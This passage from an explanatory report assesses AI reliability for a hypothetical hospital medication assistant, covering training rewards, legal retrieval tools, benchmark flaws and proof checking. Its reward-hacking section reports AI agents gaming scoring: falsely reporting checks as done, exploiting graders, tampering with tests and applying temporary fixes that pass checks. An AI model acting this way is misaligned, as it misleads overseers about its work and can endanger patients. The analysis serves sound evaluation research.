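Both scores are measured in standard deviations from the group's average. A step one standard deviation better than the alternatives gains only 0.05, while an answer one standard deviation above average adds 1 to every step. A correct answer therefore still counts far more than a good method.

The table shows results for the 4-billion-parameter model. MedCalc-Bench tests medical calculations, while MedMCQA and MMLU-Pro-Health mostly test medical knowledge.

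| Training | All seven benchmarks | MedCalc-Bench | MedMCQA | MMLU-Pro-Health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, without search | 49.9% | 13.7% | 59.7% | 63.0% |
| None, with search | 52.5% | 29.6% | 63.4% | 55.4% |
| Reward for the answer | 56.5% | 39.0% | 63.2% | 66.1% |
| Reward for the answer and each step | 61.2% | 56.5% | 64.1% | 63.5% |

Adding step rewards raised accuracy by an average of 5.8 percentage points across this model and a smaller one, compared with rewarding answers alone. The benefit depended on giving credit to particular steps. When Zhang and colleagues gave each attempt a single score for its method, the 4-billion-parameter model reached only 56.8%.

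Step rewards can miss an error that no criterion covers, such as a failure to check the patient's kidney function. They also depend on the judge's accuracy. *VeriGate* (2026) points out that models trained to score steps can be biased or miscalibrated, and that the model in training may learn to exploit their mistakes. A reliable program that checks only the final answer gives less information but is harder to exploit.

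In formal logic, a program can check the steps too. *VeriLogic* (2026) trains models on proofs written in Lean, a language in which software can verify each inference. On six logic benchmarks, its three models beat the strongest alternatives by 1.8, 6.4 and 5.0 percentage points. Part of that gain may not come from training, because the system could also repair a failed proof up to three times during the test. A valid proof can still start from a false premise. For example, Lean could confirm that a drug is safe if a patient has no allergies, but it could not check whether the patient has any.

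### Why the gains are uneven

In the medical results, rewards helped most with calculation. Accuracy on MedCalc-Bench rose from 29.6% to 56.5%, while accuracy on MedMCQA hardly changed. Practice can make a model better at a procedure, but it does not supply a fact that the model neither knows nor finds. Most of the almost 11-point gain on MMLU-Pro-Health with answer rewards recovered accuracy the model had lost when it began to search.

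These benchmarks all have answer keys because their writers chose questions that could have one, but much clinical and legal work involves questions that can't. No program can look up whether the woman with the irregular heartbeat should take warfarin. Her doctors might wait months to see the result, and a bleed wouldn't show that they chose wrongly, since she could have one even after the best available decision. A lawyer may have to advise on a point that no court has decided. In such fields, developers use ratings or model judges, which have the weaknesses described above.

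Rare dangers are another source of unevenness, because training includes few examples of them. A training episode is one attempt at one case, and training programs usually attempt each case several times. With eight attempts per case, as in *FaithMed*, a million episodes cover 125,000 cases. A situation that arises once in 100,000 cases would appear in only one or two of them. Zhang and colleagues trained for 300 rounds of 32 questions, or 9,600 questions in all, which would have about a 9% chance of including a situation this rare even once.

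Even when the case appears, the model may learn nothing from it. If each of eight attempts has a 5% chance of success, there is a 66% chance that all eight fail, leaving a reward based only on the answer with no successful attempt to reinforce. The model also has little reward to gain on average, since always mishandling the case would lose it only 0.001% of the available reward.

Developers can add examples of known dangers to the training data. A few may be enough when the cases share a rule, such as lowering the dose of many drugs for patients with failing kidneys. For facts with no shared pattern, Mohsin and colleagues argue that the number of examples needed grows at least in proportion to the number of facts. An unpredictable interaction between two drugs would be closer to this kind of fact, and developers cannot write examples of an interaction that nobody has thought of.

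### Reward hacking

A model can also learn to earn the reward without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. Suppose a scoring program reads the hospital assistant's final report to see whether the assistant checked for allergies. The assistant would earn the same reward for writing "allergies checked" whether or not it had checked, and skipping the check takes fewer steps. Training on that reward would teach the assistant to report work it had not done.

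Hard tasks make this worse. Suppose a model attempts a task eight times, fails seven times and earns the reward once through a shortcut. The average reward is 1/8, which puts the shortcut 2.6 standard deviations above average and the failures 0.4 below, so training strongly favours the shortcut. If four of the other attempts had succeeded properly, the shortcut would have been only 0.8 standard deviations above average, the same as the proper solutions.

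Consistent with this account, the survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reports that on a benchmark for agents with tools, DeepSeek-V3 exploited the scoring in 0.6% of cases, while R1-Zero, a version of the same model after reinforcement learning, did so in 13.9%. The comparison covers one model family on one test, and both models are now old. An agent can behave this way without knowing that it is being tested. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) studies agents that come across weaknesses in the scoring while exploring the files for their task, with instructions that never mention evaluation.

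Newer agents, tested with better-protected scoring, have tried to exploit it less often. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, found such attempts in 38 of 2,912 trials (1.3%) across 14 models. The highest rate was 5.3%, for Argon, a model in the middle of the ranking, so the weakest systems are not the only ones that do this. Only eight attempts earned any reward. Tampering with the grader never raised a score, because the grader used its own clean copy of the code and the checks.

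A hospital has no such grader for its daily work, and a shortcut there may look like success. *Incident-Arena* (2026), which tests agents on repairing computer systems, describes agents that deliberately used a temporary recovery instead of a lasting repair to pass the checks. In a hospital, an agent could clear a drug alert without resolving the conflict that caused it. Staff would find out only when the alert came back or the patient became ill.

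### Adversarial training

Developers might give the hospital assistant adversarial training by writing difficult inputs, such as referral letters that mix up two patients with the same surname or hide an instruction to leave out a drug.

Most of the evidence on how well this training works concerns deliberate attacks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.) calls adversarial training effective at making models resist misuse, and reports that attacks on safeguards succeed less often than before, though still fairly often. The gains carry over poorly to new kinds of attack. Developers need specific examples of a failure before they can train against it, and attackers keep finding new failures. One project collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models.

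Accidental errors, such as those caused by confusing letters, should be somewhat easier to reduce in this way than errors caused by attackers, who can adapt to the assistant's training. But Bengio and colleagues note that even a model trained with a perfect reward can fail in situations unlike those it was trained on. For example, chatbots are more likely to act harmfully in languages that are rare in their training data. An assistant trained on difficult English letters could therefore still fail on an ordinary letter in Swahili.

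### What longer reasoning changes

Users can often raise a model's reasoning budget, which is how much it may write before it answers. This generally improves accuracy. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) confirmed this on GPQA, a benchmark of difficult science questions, though its main subject was how consistent a model's errors are.

They divide error into a consistent part, called bias, and an inconsistent part, called variance. Suppose the hospital assistant has a probability p of getting a patient's list right. Counting a right list as 1 and a wrong one as 0, and measuring error as the average squared distance from 1, gives

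1 − p = (1 − p)² + p(1 − p)

The first term on the right is bias squared and the second is variance, which measures inconsistency. The erratic assistant is right 90% of the time with every patient, so its error of 0.1 splits into 0.01 of bias squared and 0.09 of variance, which makes variance 90% of the error. The steady assistant always fails with the same patients, so none of its error is variance. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error due to variance "error-incoherence".

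The researchers asked models including Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini each question at least 30 times. The longer the models reasoned, the larger the share of their errors that was inconsistent. Harder questions call for more reasoning, which could explain the pattern, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were more inconsistent. Programming agents' errors were also more inconsistent when the agents took more actions. However, raising the reasoning budget made errors slightly more consistent in most models.

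A larger inconsistent share doesn't mean more errors. If the erratic assistant's accuracy had improved from 50% to 90% with every patient, its errors would have fallen by four-fifths while the inconsistent share rose from 50% to 90%. Much of the criticism of the paper concerns this point. The blogger RobertM objects in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* that the technical meaning of "incoherence" differs from the ordinary one. In replies to that post, the researchers agreed that the word had caused confusion and that they had overstated some implications, but defended the link with task length as "extremely robust".

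*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* accepts the link between longer reasoning and inconsistent errors but questions its cause. Long arguments can plausibly support more of the answer choices than short ones can, so the pattern may come from the questions rather than the models. A hospital could still expect errors in long reasoning to vary between runs, but it could not assume that shorter reasoning would make the assistant more consistent. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* adds that inconsistent errors have several causes, each needing a different remedy.

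Longer reasoning also gives a model more chances to introduce an unsupported claim. Zhang and colleagues describe medical reasoning that drifts from the patient's details or cites irrelevant evidence, sometimes even when the final answer is correct. If each step had a 1% chance of adding an unsupported claim that no later step corrected, ten steps would contain at least one such claim about 10% of the time, and fifty steps about 40%. Models do correct some of their own mistakes, which may be why larger reasoning budgets usually help. But Hägele and colleagues also cite several 2025 studies in which extended reasoning worsened performance, so a hospital would have to test the assistant at the reasoning budget it planned to use.

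## Giving the system documents to answer from

Training cannot teach the hospital assistant which drugs a doctor stopped this morning, so the assistant has to look them up. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software searches a collection of documents and adds the passages it finds to the model's input, and the model uses them to answer. RAG reduces the errors a model makes when it answers from memory, and a hospital can keep the facts current by updating the collection instead of retraining the model.

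Retrieval has several steps, and each can fail. Much of the evidence comes from legal research, because legal answers need citations and researchers can look up what the cited sources say.

### Preparing the collection

Before anyone asks a question, the operator chooses the documents and software cuts them into passages, often a few paragraphs long. The search cannot find a document that the operator left out. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) tested research tools on unemployment insurance law in the American states. One tool, STARA, searched only statutes, so it missed rules on part-time work that Utah, Oregon and Nevada keep in regulations or policy documents. Users cannot tell from an answer that a document is missing. To find such gaps, testers have to ask questions whose answers they already know and check whether the collection contains the source.

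A document can also be out of date. For Michigan, STARA gave an old method of calculating weekly benefits because the state still keeps it in its code, although it applies only to claims from before October 2000. The question had not specified whether expired rules counted. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024), a Stanford University study of commercial tools, reports that LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI answered a question about abortion law with a test from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the US Supreme Court overruled in 2022. The tool cited a different case that described the test and had not itself been overturned, so a lawyer who checked only whether the cited case was still valid would have missed the error. Testers are more likely to catch such errors if they ask questions whose answers have recently changed.

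Splitting a document into passages can separate a rule from its exception. A hospital guideline might give the usual dose of a blood thinner in one paragraph and a lower dose for patients with failing kidneys in the next. A model given only the first paragraph can report it faithfully and still endanger a patient. STARA reduced this risk by attaching definitions, cross-references and the surrounding provisions to each passage. A checker can notice a missing exception only by reading the original document around the passage.

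### Finding the right passages

The system next turns the user's request into a search query. A keyword search for "warfarin" would miss a record that lists the drug only as Coumadin, a brand name. STARA used keyword filters to save computing time, and these sometimes excluded provisions with unusual wording. Of the 69 rules it missed, 24 came from two questions, on which the states' wording varies widely.

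Asking the same question in a different way can show that an answer depends on how the query is written. Afane and colleagues put 24 questions to Lexis+ AI, first as part of a survey of all the states and then for three states at a time. Half the answers changed, and accuracy rose from 66% to 83%. This check would not have exposed the errors in Westlaw's tool, which answered "yes" to all 24 questions both times and was wrong on seven.

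The search software then ranks the passages. One common method gives a higher score to passages that share words with the query, especially rare words. Another uses a model to convert the query and each passage into long lists of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The system sends only the highest-ranked passages to the language model. If it sends ten and the right passage ranks eleventh, the model has to answer without it.

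Similar wording can mislead the ranking. When Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, an invented judge, it returned a real case called *Luther v. Locke*. They suspect the search matched the word "judge" and the name of the plaintiff, William Luther. Testers can measure ranking failures by marking the right passage for each of a sample of questions and counting how often the model receives it. Giving the model more passages would include more of the right ones, but Magesh and colleagues cite evidence that irrelevant passages make answers worse.

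Neither keyword search nor search by meaning is always better. Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, compared the two on questions about European data protection law. With OpenAI's GPT-5, 20% of answers contained an unsupported or contradicted claim after a keyword search and 36% after a search by meaning. With the older GPT-4, the figures were 31% after a keyword search and 20% after a search by meaning. A hospital therefore has to test its search method together with the model it plans to use.

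When the right passage is absent, the model should report that it has no source. Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, tested this with 5,314 excerpts from American court opinions, each with the description of a cited ruling blanked out. The models had to pick the missing description from five candidates or choose "none of these". For 1,670 excerpts, Demir replaced the right description with a similar one from another case, so "none of these" was the correct answer. Six language models picked a wrong description in 38% to 86% of these excerpts. Most were inexpensive models, and all ran with little or no intermediate reasoning, so the figures may overstate the problem for the strongest systems.

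Demir also tested models that give a probability for each option instead of writing text. The most cautious of these chose a wrong description in 30% of the altered excerpts, but also answered "none of these" in 26% of the excerpts where the right description was present. Training a model to abstain produced a similar trade-off.

### Writing the answer and citing sources

A model given the right passage may still write something the passage does not support. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research attributed a rule about repaying fraudulent loans to a Supreme Court case that had decided the opposite. In another answer, it presented a company's promise to its customers as the court's view. Both passages contained the relevant words, but the model confused what the court decided with what it described.

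Afane and colleagues found the same weakness in Westlaw's survey tool. They asked which states may deduct food stamp debts from unemployment benefits. The tool wrongly listed 20 states, often because it had found a law about a different deduction, such as child support. A reader can notice these errors by comparing each claim with the passage cited for it.

Some claims have no citation to check. Magesh and colleagues repeatedly saw Westlaw's tool give a rule from an overruled case without citing it. They suspect the software wrote the answer first, then added citations and left out any case marked as no longer good law. If so, a feature meant to keep such cases out of the citations left their rules in the text and removed the reader's best way to check them. Testers can catch this by counting every uncited claim as a failure.

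### How small failures add up

Consider a hospital assistant that finds the right guideline passage 95% of the time. The passage is current 99% of the time, and the model reports it faithfully 97% of the time. If these failures are independent, the share of sound answers is

0.95 × 0.99 × 0.97 ≈ 0.91

About 9% of answers then rest on a missing, outdated or misreported passage, although no single step fails more than 5% of the time. This estimate assumes that the steps fail independently, but the assumption makes little difference in this example. The share of sound answers would be 91% if no answer had more than one failure, and 95% if the failures overlapped as much as possible. The hospital can avoid the assumption by measuring each step only on cases where the earlier steps succeeded, because multiplying those success rates gives the exact share of sound answers.

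Improving the weakest step helps most. Perfect reporting would raise the share of sound answers to 94%, and perfect searching to 96%, but neither comes near the hospital's target. Even if each list needed only one such search and only one unsound answer in 100 led to harm that nobody prevented, about 88 in 100,000 lists would contain a harmful error, against a limit of one. Most lists would need more than one search. If each list had eight drugs, each looked up separately, only about 48% of lists would be sound throughout.

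### The Stanford study

LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, dominate legal research in the United States. Both launched retrieval-based tools in late 2023 and early 2024, and LexisNexis promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Magesh and colleagues tested three of these tools on 202 questions in the spring of 2024. They registered the questions in advance so that they could not later pick only the ones the tools got wrong.

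Eighty of the questions covered general legal research, and 70 concerned law that varies between places or had changed over time. Another 22 contained a false assumption, and 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion. The researchers graded the answers by hand. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support its claims. They counted refusals and correct answers without citations as incomplete.

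| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated share of complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | 20% | 62% | 17% | about 45% |

All three tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4 did without documents. But Ask Practical Law AI did so largely by leaving questions unanswered, because it searched only articles by the company's own lawyers. Westlaw's answers were the longest, averaging 350 words compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, which gave them more chances to include an error.

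These figures are now out of date. LexisNexis had released a new version of its tool before the final paper appeared. The researchers also chose many questions to probe suspected weaknesses, so the tools might have made fewer errors in a lawyer's ordinary work. However, hallucinations were common on the general questions too.

### Legal tools in 2025 and 2026

*VLAIR* (2025), by Vals, an American company that evaluates AI systems, reports much more favourable results. Law firms supplied 200 research questions, and lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing who or what had written them. Three specialised tools, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage, averaged 80% for accuracy on the questions they answered. ChatGPT with web search also scored 80%. The specialised tools scored an average of six points higher than ChatGPT for citing relevant and valid sources.

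The four AI products scored between 74% and 78% on a combined measure of accuracy, sources and presentation, while lawyers working without generative AI scored 69%. All but one of the participants did markedly worse on questions involving the law of more than one jurisdiction.

Companies could withdraw their products before Vals published the results, which probably raised the averages. According to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025), at least one major vendor took part and then kept its results private. Neither LexisNexis nor Westlaw appears in the published comparison.

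Both companies' tools did poorly in tests by Afane and colleagues, which used 1,647 yes-or-no questions. Westlaw's survey tool got 58% right and Lexis+ AI got 64%. Answering "yes" every time would have scored 50%. Westlaw's tool found 91% of the rules that existed, but only half of its "yes" answers were correct. Lexis+ AI found 29% of the rules. Missing a rule may be worse for a lawyer than a false "yes", because a false "yes" comes with a source the lawyer can check.

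STARA scored 83%, and 92% after the researchers corrected the answer key, which came from a survey that lawyers at the US Department of Labor compile over six months. Of STARA's 181 apparent false alarms, 135 were real legal provisions that the lawyers had left out. Retrieval can therefore find rules that experts miss. However, some of the researchers had helped to build STARA, and the team corrected the key fully only for STARA's answers. They also gave Westlaw's tool much less background with each question, because it accepted no more than 300 characters. The true gap between the two tools is probably somewhat smaller, but when the researchers checked 47 of the Westlaw tool's apparent false alarms, only five were real provisions.

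These results cannot show whether legal tools have improved since 2024, because the studies used different questions and tested different features. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) describes each such study as a snapshot of particular tools on specific tasks, and notes that the products change faster than new evaluations appear.

Das and colleagues divided answers from eight research systems into single factual claims and checked whether the evidence supported each one. Between 8% and 48% of answers contained at least one claim that the evidence contradicted or did not support. The best system, which combined keyword search with GPT-5, made such errors in only 1.5% of its claims about data protection law, yet 20% of its answers contained at least one. Its answers averaged 18 claims, and if each claim had an independent 1.5% chance of error, about 24% of answers would contain an error.

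The study tests claims, so it does not establish how often a citation points to the wrong passage. Its results on a second body of law, a civil code in French, also need caution. For the best system, a stricter count that includes only contradicted claims is 16.6%, while the main count is 8.3%. The stricter count should never be higher, so the two cannot both rest on the same comparison.

### Invented citations in court filings

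Damien Charlotin's database *AI Hallucination Cases* lists legal decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on material invented by AI. According to the software vendor Vaquill, it listed 2,184 cases on 10 October 2026, 1,492 of them in the United States. The total had nearly doubled in less than seven months, from the 1,174 that the Los Angeles Times reported in March in *How a custody fight over an old dog* (2026).

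We can't calculate an error rate from this count, because nobody knows how many court filings people write with AI. If the number were 100,000, 2,184 cases would be about 2%, and if it were 10 million, about 0.02%. Pan and colleagues make the same point about AI incidents in general, since operators rarely record how much their systems are used.

The count also includes only errors that came to a court's attention. Eugene Volokh, a law professor at UCLA, believes thousands of others may have escaped notice. In the custody case from the newspaper's headline, one lawyer cited two invented decisions, and the opposing firm repeated them in its own filings and in a draft order that the judge signed. Judges' staff have made the same kind of error. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) reports that in October 2026 a federal appeals court took a Mississippi judge off a case after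 a law clerk's AI-assisted draft led to an order that cited a nonexistent decision.

A rising count could mean that more people use AI, that courts check more carefully or that models make more errors. Demir cites a study in which the rate of false citations did not consistently fall across eight generations of ChatGPT models, but the study tested the models directly.

The database also cannot show which tools are safest. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports that most of the cases involve general chatbots, and presents this as a sign that specialised legal tools are more reliable. They may be, but chatbots would also account for most of the cases if people used them much more often.

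### Why a real citation can hide a wrong answer

A lawyer can detect an invented case in a minute by searching for its name, and software can do this automatically. The search won't catch a real case cited for the wrong point. To find that error, the lawyer has to work out what the court decided, check that the decision still stands and compare it with the claim. Magesh and colleagues consider these errors potentially more dangerous than invented cases because they are harder to catch. A public defender quoted in *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) gives the example of asking whether Missouri recognises temporary insanity as a defence. A tool might give a plausible answer and cite a real case, but a lawyer who reads the case finds that it doesn't support the answer.

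Even an accurate summary of a legal authority may not be enough. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that the authority must also support the claim for the relevant place, date, court and stage of the proceedings. For example, an Ohio ruling may be real, current and correctly described but still not settle a question in Texas.

Errors of this kind can remain after hours of work. In *United States v. Farris*, which a federal appeals court decided in April 2026, a lawyer had his staff produce a first draft with Westlaw's CoCounsel and spent six hours adding to it. The brief he filed still misquoted and misrepresented earlier decisions, according to Reed Smith's *What happens when artificial intelligence meets legal briefs*.

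Recorded cases cannot establish how common these errors are compared with invented citations. Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) cites an analysis of 3,609 errors in American cases, of which 53% were invented citations, 26% misrepresented real decisions and 20% were false quotations. Demir, using a public tracker with 2,203 court matters, reports that 933 (42%) included a real authority cited for something it did not support. If misrepresentations are harder to notice, both sources undercount them. It is reasonable to infer that they are, given the work involved in checking, but these counts do not measure how many errors of either kind readers miss.

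Retrieval is likely to change the mix of errors. A tool that links only to documents in its own database can prevent most invented citations, so a larger share of the remaining errors will cite a real source. In the hospital, a line that continues a heart drug might link to a genuine letter from the patient's cardiologist. A pharmacist who opened the link would see the right patient, a recent date and the name of the drug, but would have to read on to learn that the cardiologist had stopped it. The assistant could show the relevant sentence beside each line to make checking quicker, but the pharmacist would then depend on the assistant to choose the right one.

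## Giving the system tools that compute and check

Retrieval can supply a child's weight and the recommended dose per kilogram, but the hospital assistant still has to multiply them, and a language model sometimes makes arithmetic mistakes that a calculator would not. Developers therefore let models pass exact work to ordinary programs, and they use other programs or models to check the output.

These tools differ in how much a good result guarantees. The table lists them with the strongest guarantee first.

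| Tool | What it establishes | What it assumes | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof checker | A program or argument meets its formal specification in every case the specification covers | The specification states what people want | Any harm the specification does not exclude |
| Rule-based check | A finished output breaks none of the listed rules | The rules are right, and so are the data they use | Errors that no rule covers |
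| Calculator or database | The exact answer to one calculation or query | The model chose the right tool and entered the right values | Wrong values, wrong formulas and mistakes in the records |
| Test suite | A program gives the expected results on the tested inputs | The expected results are right | Failures on other inputs |
| Code execution | What a program does with one input | The program does the right task | Mistakes in the program's logic |
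| Model judge | A second model found no error | The judge can recognise the error | Errors the judge misses |

The order is approximate. For example, a calculator is as exact as any rule, but it handles only one step in writing a medication list, while a rule can apply to the finished list.

### How a wrong dose survives exact arithmetic

Suppose a child weighs 20 kg and needs 15 mg of a painkiller per kilogram, so the right dose is 300 mg. The referral letter gives the weight as 44 pounds, and the assistant enters 44 in the calculator as kilograms. The calculator correctly multiplies 44 by 15 and returns 660 mg, more than twice the right dose. Confusing milligrams with micrograms would make the dose wrong by a factor of a thousand, and the arithmetic would still be correct.

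Some obvious checks would pass this dose. An adult maximum of 1,000 mg would allow 660 mg. A limit of 15 mg per kilogram would also allow it if the checking program used the same wrong weight, because 660 divided by 44 is 15. To catch the error, the program needs a second piece of information, such as the child's age, since a typical six-year-old weighs far less than 44 kg.

Even with the right weight, the assistant could use a calculator meant for adults. It could also misread a correct result. If the calculator returns 1,200 mg as the daily total, to be split into four doses, the assistant might write 1,200 mg for each dose. It could misread database results too. A search for a patient's allergies that finds nothing may mean that the patient has none, that nobody recorded them or that the assistant misspelled the name.

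Pan and colleagues describe choosing the wrong tool and skipping a validation step as failures of the "operational loop". These failures can happen even when each output looks plausible on its own. They add that a change in a tool's format can undermine an otherwise capable model. For example, if an update made the records system return weights in pounds instead of kilograms, an assistant that had read them correctly for a year could get every child's dose wrong.

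A calculator can still be very useful. Suppose 50,000 of the hospital's million lists a year include a dose based on weight, and the assistant alone would miscalculate 1% of those doses. The calculator would prevent all 500 of these errors. But if the assistant enters a wrong weight or unit in one case in 1,000, 50 doses a year would still be wrong. That is five times the annual limit if all are harmful and nobody corrects them.

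For longer calculations, the assistant can write a short program and run it. A crash reveals that something is wrong, but many mistakes don't cause one. For example, a program that adds up the paracetamol in three prescriptions might skip an entry with a blank unit and return a total that is too low.

### Faulty tests

A test suite runs a program on chosen inputs and compares the results with what the testers expect. It gives no direct evidence about untested inputs. There are about 255 billion ways to choose five drugs from a list of 500, so even a million tests would cover only one combination in 255,000. Programmers learn about more cases than they run, because they pick tests that stand for many similar cases, but they have to judge which cases are similar.

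People also make mistakes in the tests. Good evidence comes from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks that OpenAI published in 2024. Each task comes from a problem that programmers reported and fixed in an open-source project. The model sees the problem description and the code but not the tests. It succeeds if its change makes the failing tests pass and breaks nothing that worked before. Three engineers reviewed each of 1,699 candidate tasks, and OpenAI kept the 500 that seemed sound.

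In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported an audit of 138 of these tasks, which the company's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). In 49 of the flawed tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need. For example, one task was to make a diagram program read a certain kind of label in the code. Its tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name that was not in the description, so correct solutions that used another name failed. In 26 more tasks, the tests checked for features that were missing from the description. One description covered a single bug in a mathematical function, while the tests covered three.

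The 59.4% applies only to these hard tasks. If the other 362 were all sound, about 16% of the whole benchmark would be faulty. The true share could be higher, because the audit focused on unsolved tasks. Tests that are too strict tend to show up there because they make good models fail, but the audit would usually have missed tests that are too lenient, since models pass them.

Passing these tests is also weaker evidence of skill than it seems. All leading models OpenAI examined could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the description, for some tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Its written reasoning for one of these tasks mentioned an option that the hidden tests required and that the project had added in a later version.

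OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and later audited it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. Five engineers reviewed each of the 286 and identified 249 as broken, or 34.1% of the benchmark. A parallel review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, identified 200, or 27.4%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

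By then the best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks were broken, the top-scoring model must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some of the broken tasks had tests that covered too little of the requested feature, so an incomplete solution could pass.

For a critical use, lenient tests are more dangerous than strict ones because they can let a bad program reach hospital wards. A strict test that rejects a good program wastes the developer's time. The engineers chose low test coverage as the main problem in 9.4% of the SWE-bench Pro tasks. Developers who use such tests as rewards can also train a model to exploit the gaps.

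### Rules and model judges

For some errors, the hospital can check every list instead of a sample. A short program can reject any list that includes a drug from the patient's recorded allergies, and it will apply this rule the same way every time. But it guarantees only that those drugs are absent, so it would pass a list that left out an essential heart drug. Rules can also be too strict, like the test that accepted only one function name. A fixed limit on morphine, for example, might block the right dose for a patient who has taken the drug for years.

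No short rule can establish whether a list agrees with a cardiologist's letter. A model judge can try, by reading both and reporting any conflict. Its value depends on how many wrong lists it misses and how many correct lists it rejects.

The SWE-bench Pro audit gives a rough estimate of the first rate for one difficult kind of judging. The agents could inspect the code, run the tests and study failed attempts, and OpenAI repeated their reviews several times. If the engineers were right about all 249 broken tasks, the agents' review missed between 49 and 86 of them, or 20% to 35%, depending on how much the two sets overlapped. The agents did worst with lenient tests. Their review identified these as the main problem in 4.1% of the benchmark, less than half the engineers' figure. False alarms seem to have been less common, since OpenAI reports that "not broken" was never the engineers' most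 common label for a flagged task.

These figures may overstate how well the agents performed. A researcher made the final decision in the agents' review, and the engineers could consult the automated analysis after forming their own first opinion. Neither group examined the 445 tasks that the filter had let through, so the figures do not account for any flaws that the filter missed.

A judge that missed 20% of Version B's roughly 1,000 wrong lists a year would let 200 through. If all the wrong lists were harmful, the judge could miss no more than 1% of them to meet the hospital's limit of 10. Each percentage point of false alarms would send almost 10,000 correct lists to a pharmacist. The judge may also miss the kinds of mistakes the assistant makes, especially if both run on the same model.

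### What a proof checker establishes

A proof can cover cases that nobody has tried. To show that the sum of two even numbers is always even, a mathematician writes them as 2a and 2b and observes that their sum is 2(a + b), which is even. This proves it for every pair of even numbers, which no amount of testing could do. Similarly, a programmer can prove that a dose calculator never returns more than the permitted maximum, whatever weight a user enters.

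In the proof language Lean, an author states a theorem and writes a proof. A relatively small program called the kernel then checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed logical rules, so nobody has to trust the author. If an AI model writes a thousand bad proofs and one good one, the kernel should accept only the good one. Readers still need to check for the keyword "sorry", which marks a missing part of a proof, and for any axioms the author has added, which are unproved assumptions.

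The kernel is software, and it has had faults. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an apparent disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous unsolved problem about sequences of whole numbers. He had produced it with help from AI, and Lean accepted it. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (De Moura, 2026) explains that the kernel failed to check one part of an unusual definition. De Moura, who created Lean, and his colleagues released a fix an hour after receiving a report of the fault.

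An independently written checker had also accepted the false proof, because of an unrelated fault that its developers had already fixed in a newer version. De Moura concludes that a second checker is still worthwhile, since the proof had to exploit two different faults, but that users need the current version of both checkers. Faults like these are much less worrying than a judge that misses a fifth of errors.

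Writing proofs in this detail is also getting faster. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, an unreleased OpenAI model took about 88 hours to find a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. Translating the solution into Lean and verifying it took another 17 hours.

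### Checked and unchecked mathematics

On 6 October 2026, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from the same model, in 372 groups of related results, with Lean versions of "many of the proofs". noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* describes the ten results that OpenAI had released in August, each with a Lean proof. Lean had checked less than half of the October release.

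Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), citing OpenAI's own repository, reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean proof. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), from a blog by mathematicians who use Lean, reports that about 45% of the papers have at least some Lean code. The difference matters because some of the code proves only part of what a paper claims.

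Errors soon appeared in the unchecked papers. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a wrong plus or minus sign had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others relied on. None of the three withdrawn manuscripts had a Lean version. The kernel should catch a sign error, because a later step would no longer follow. Mint reports that OpenAI revised 14 more manuscripts to correct problems with proofs, statements, assumptions and citations.

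Three withdrawals out of 722 do not give an error rate, because specialists had hardly begun to read the rest. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but he expects some of the proofs that Lean has not checked to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Unchecked results can also depend on one another. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes a 62-page proof, about which equations have solutions in fractions, that relies on two other new, unconfirmed results from the release. The paper also notes that repairs are normal in advanced mathematics, so the 14 revisions alone do not show that the model is more error-prone than people.

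### Whether the formal statement is the right one

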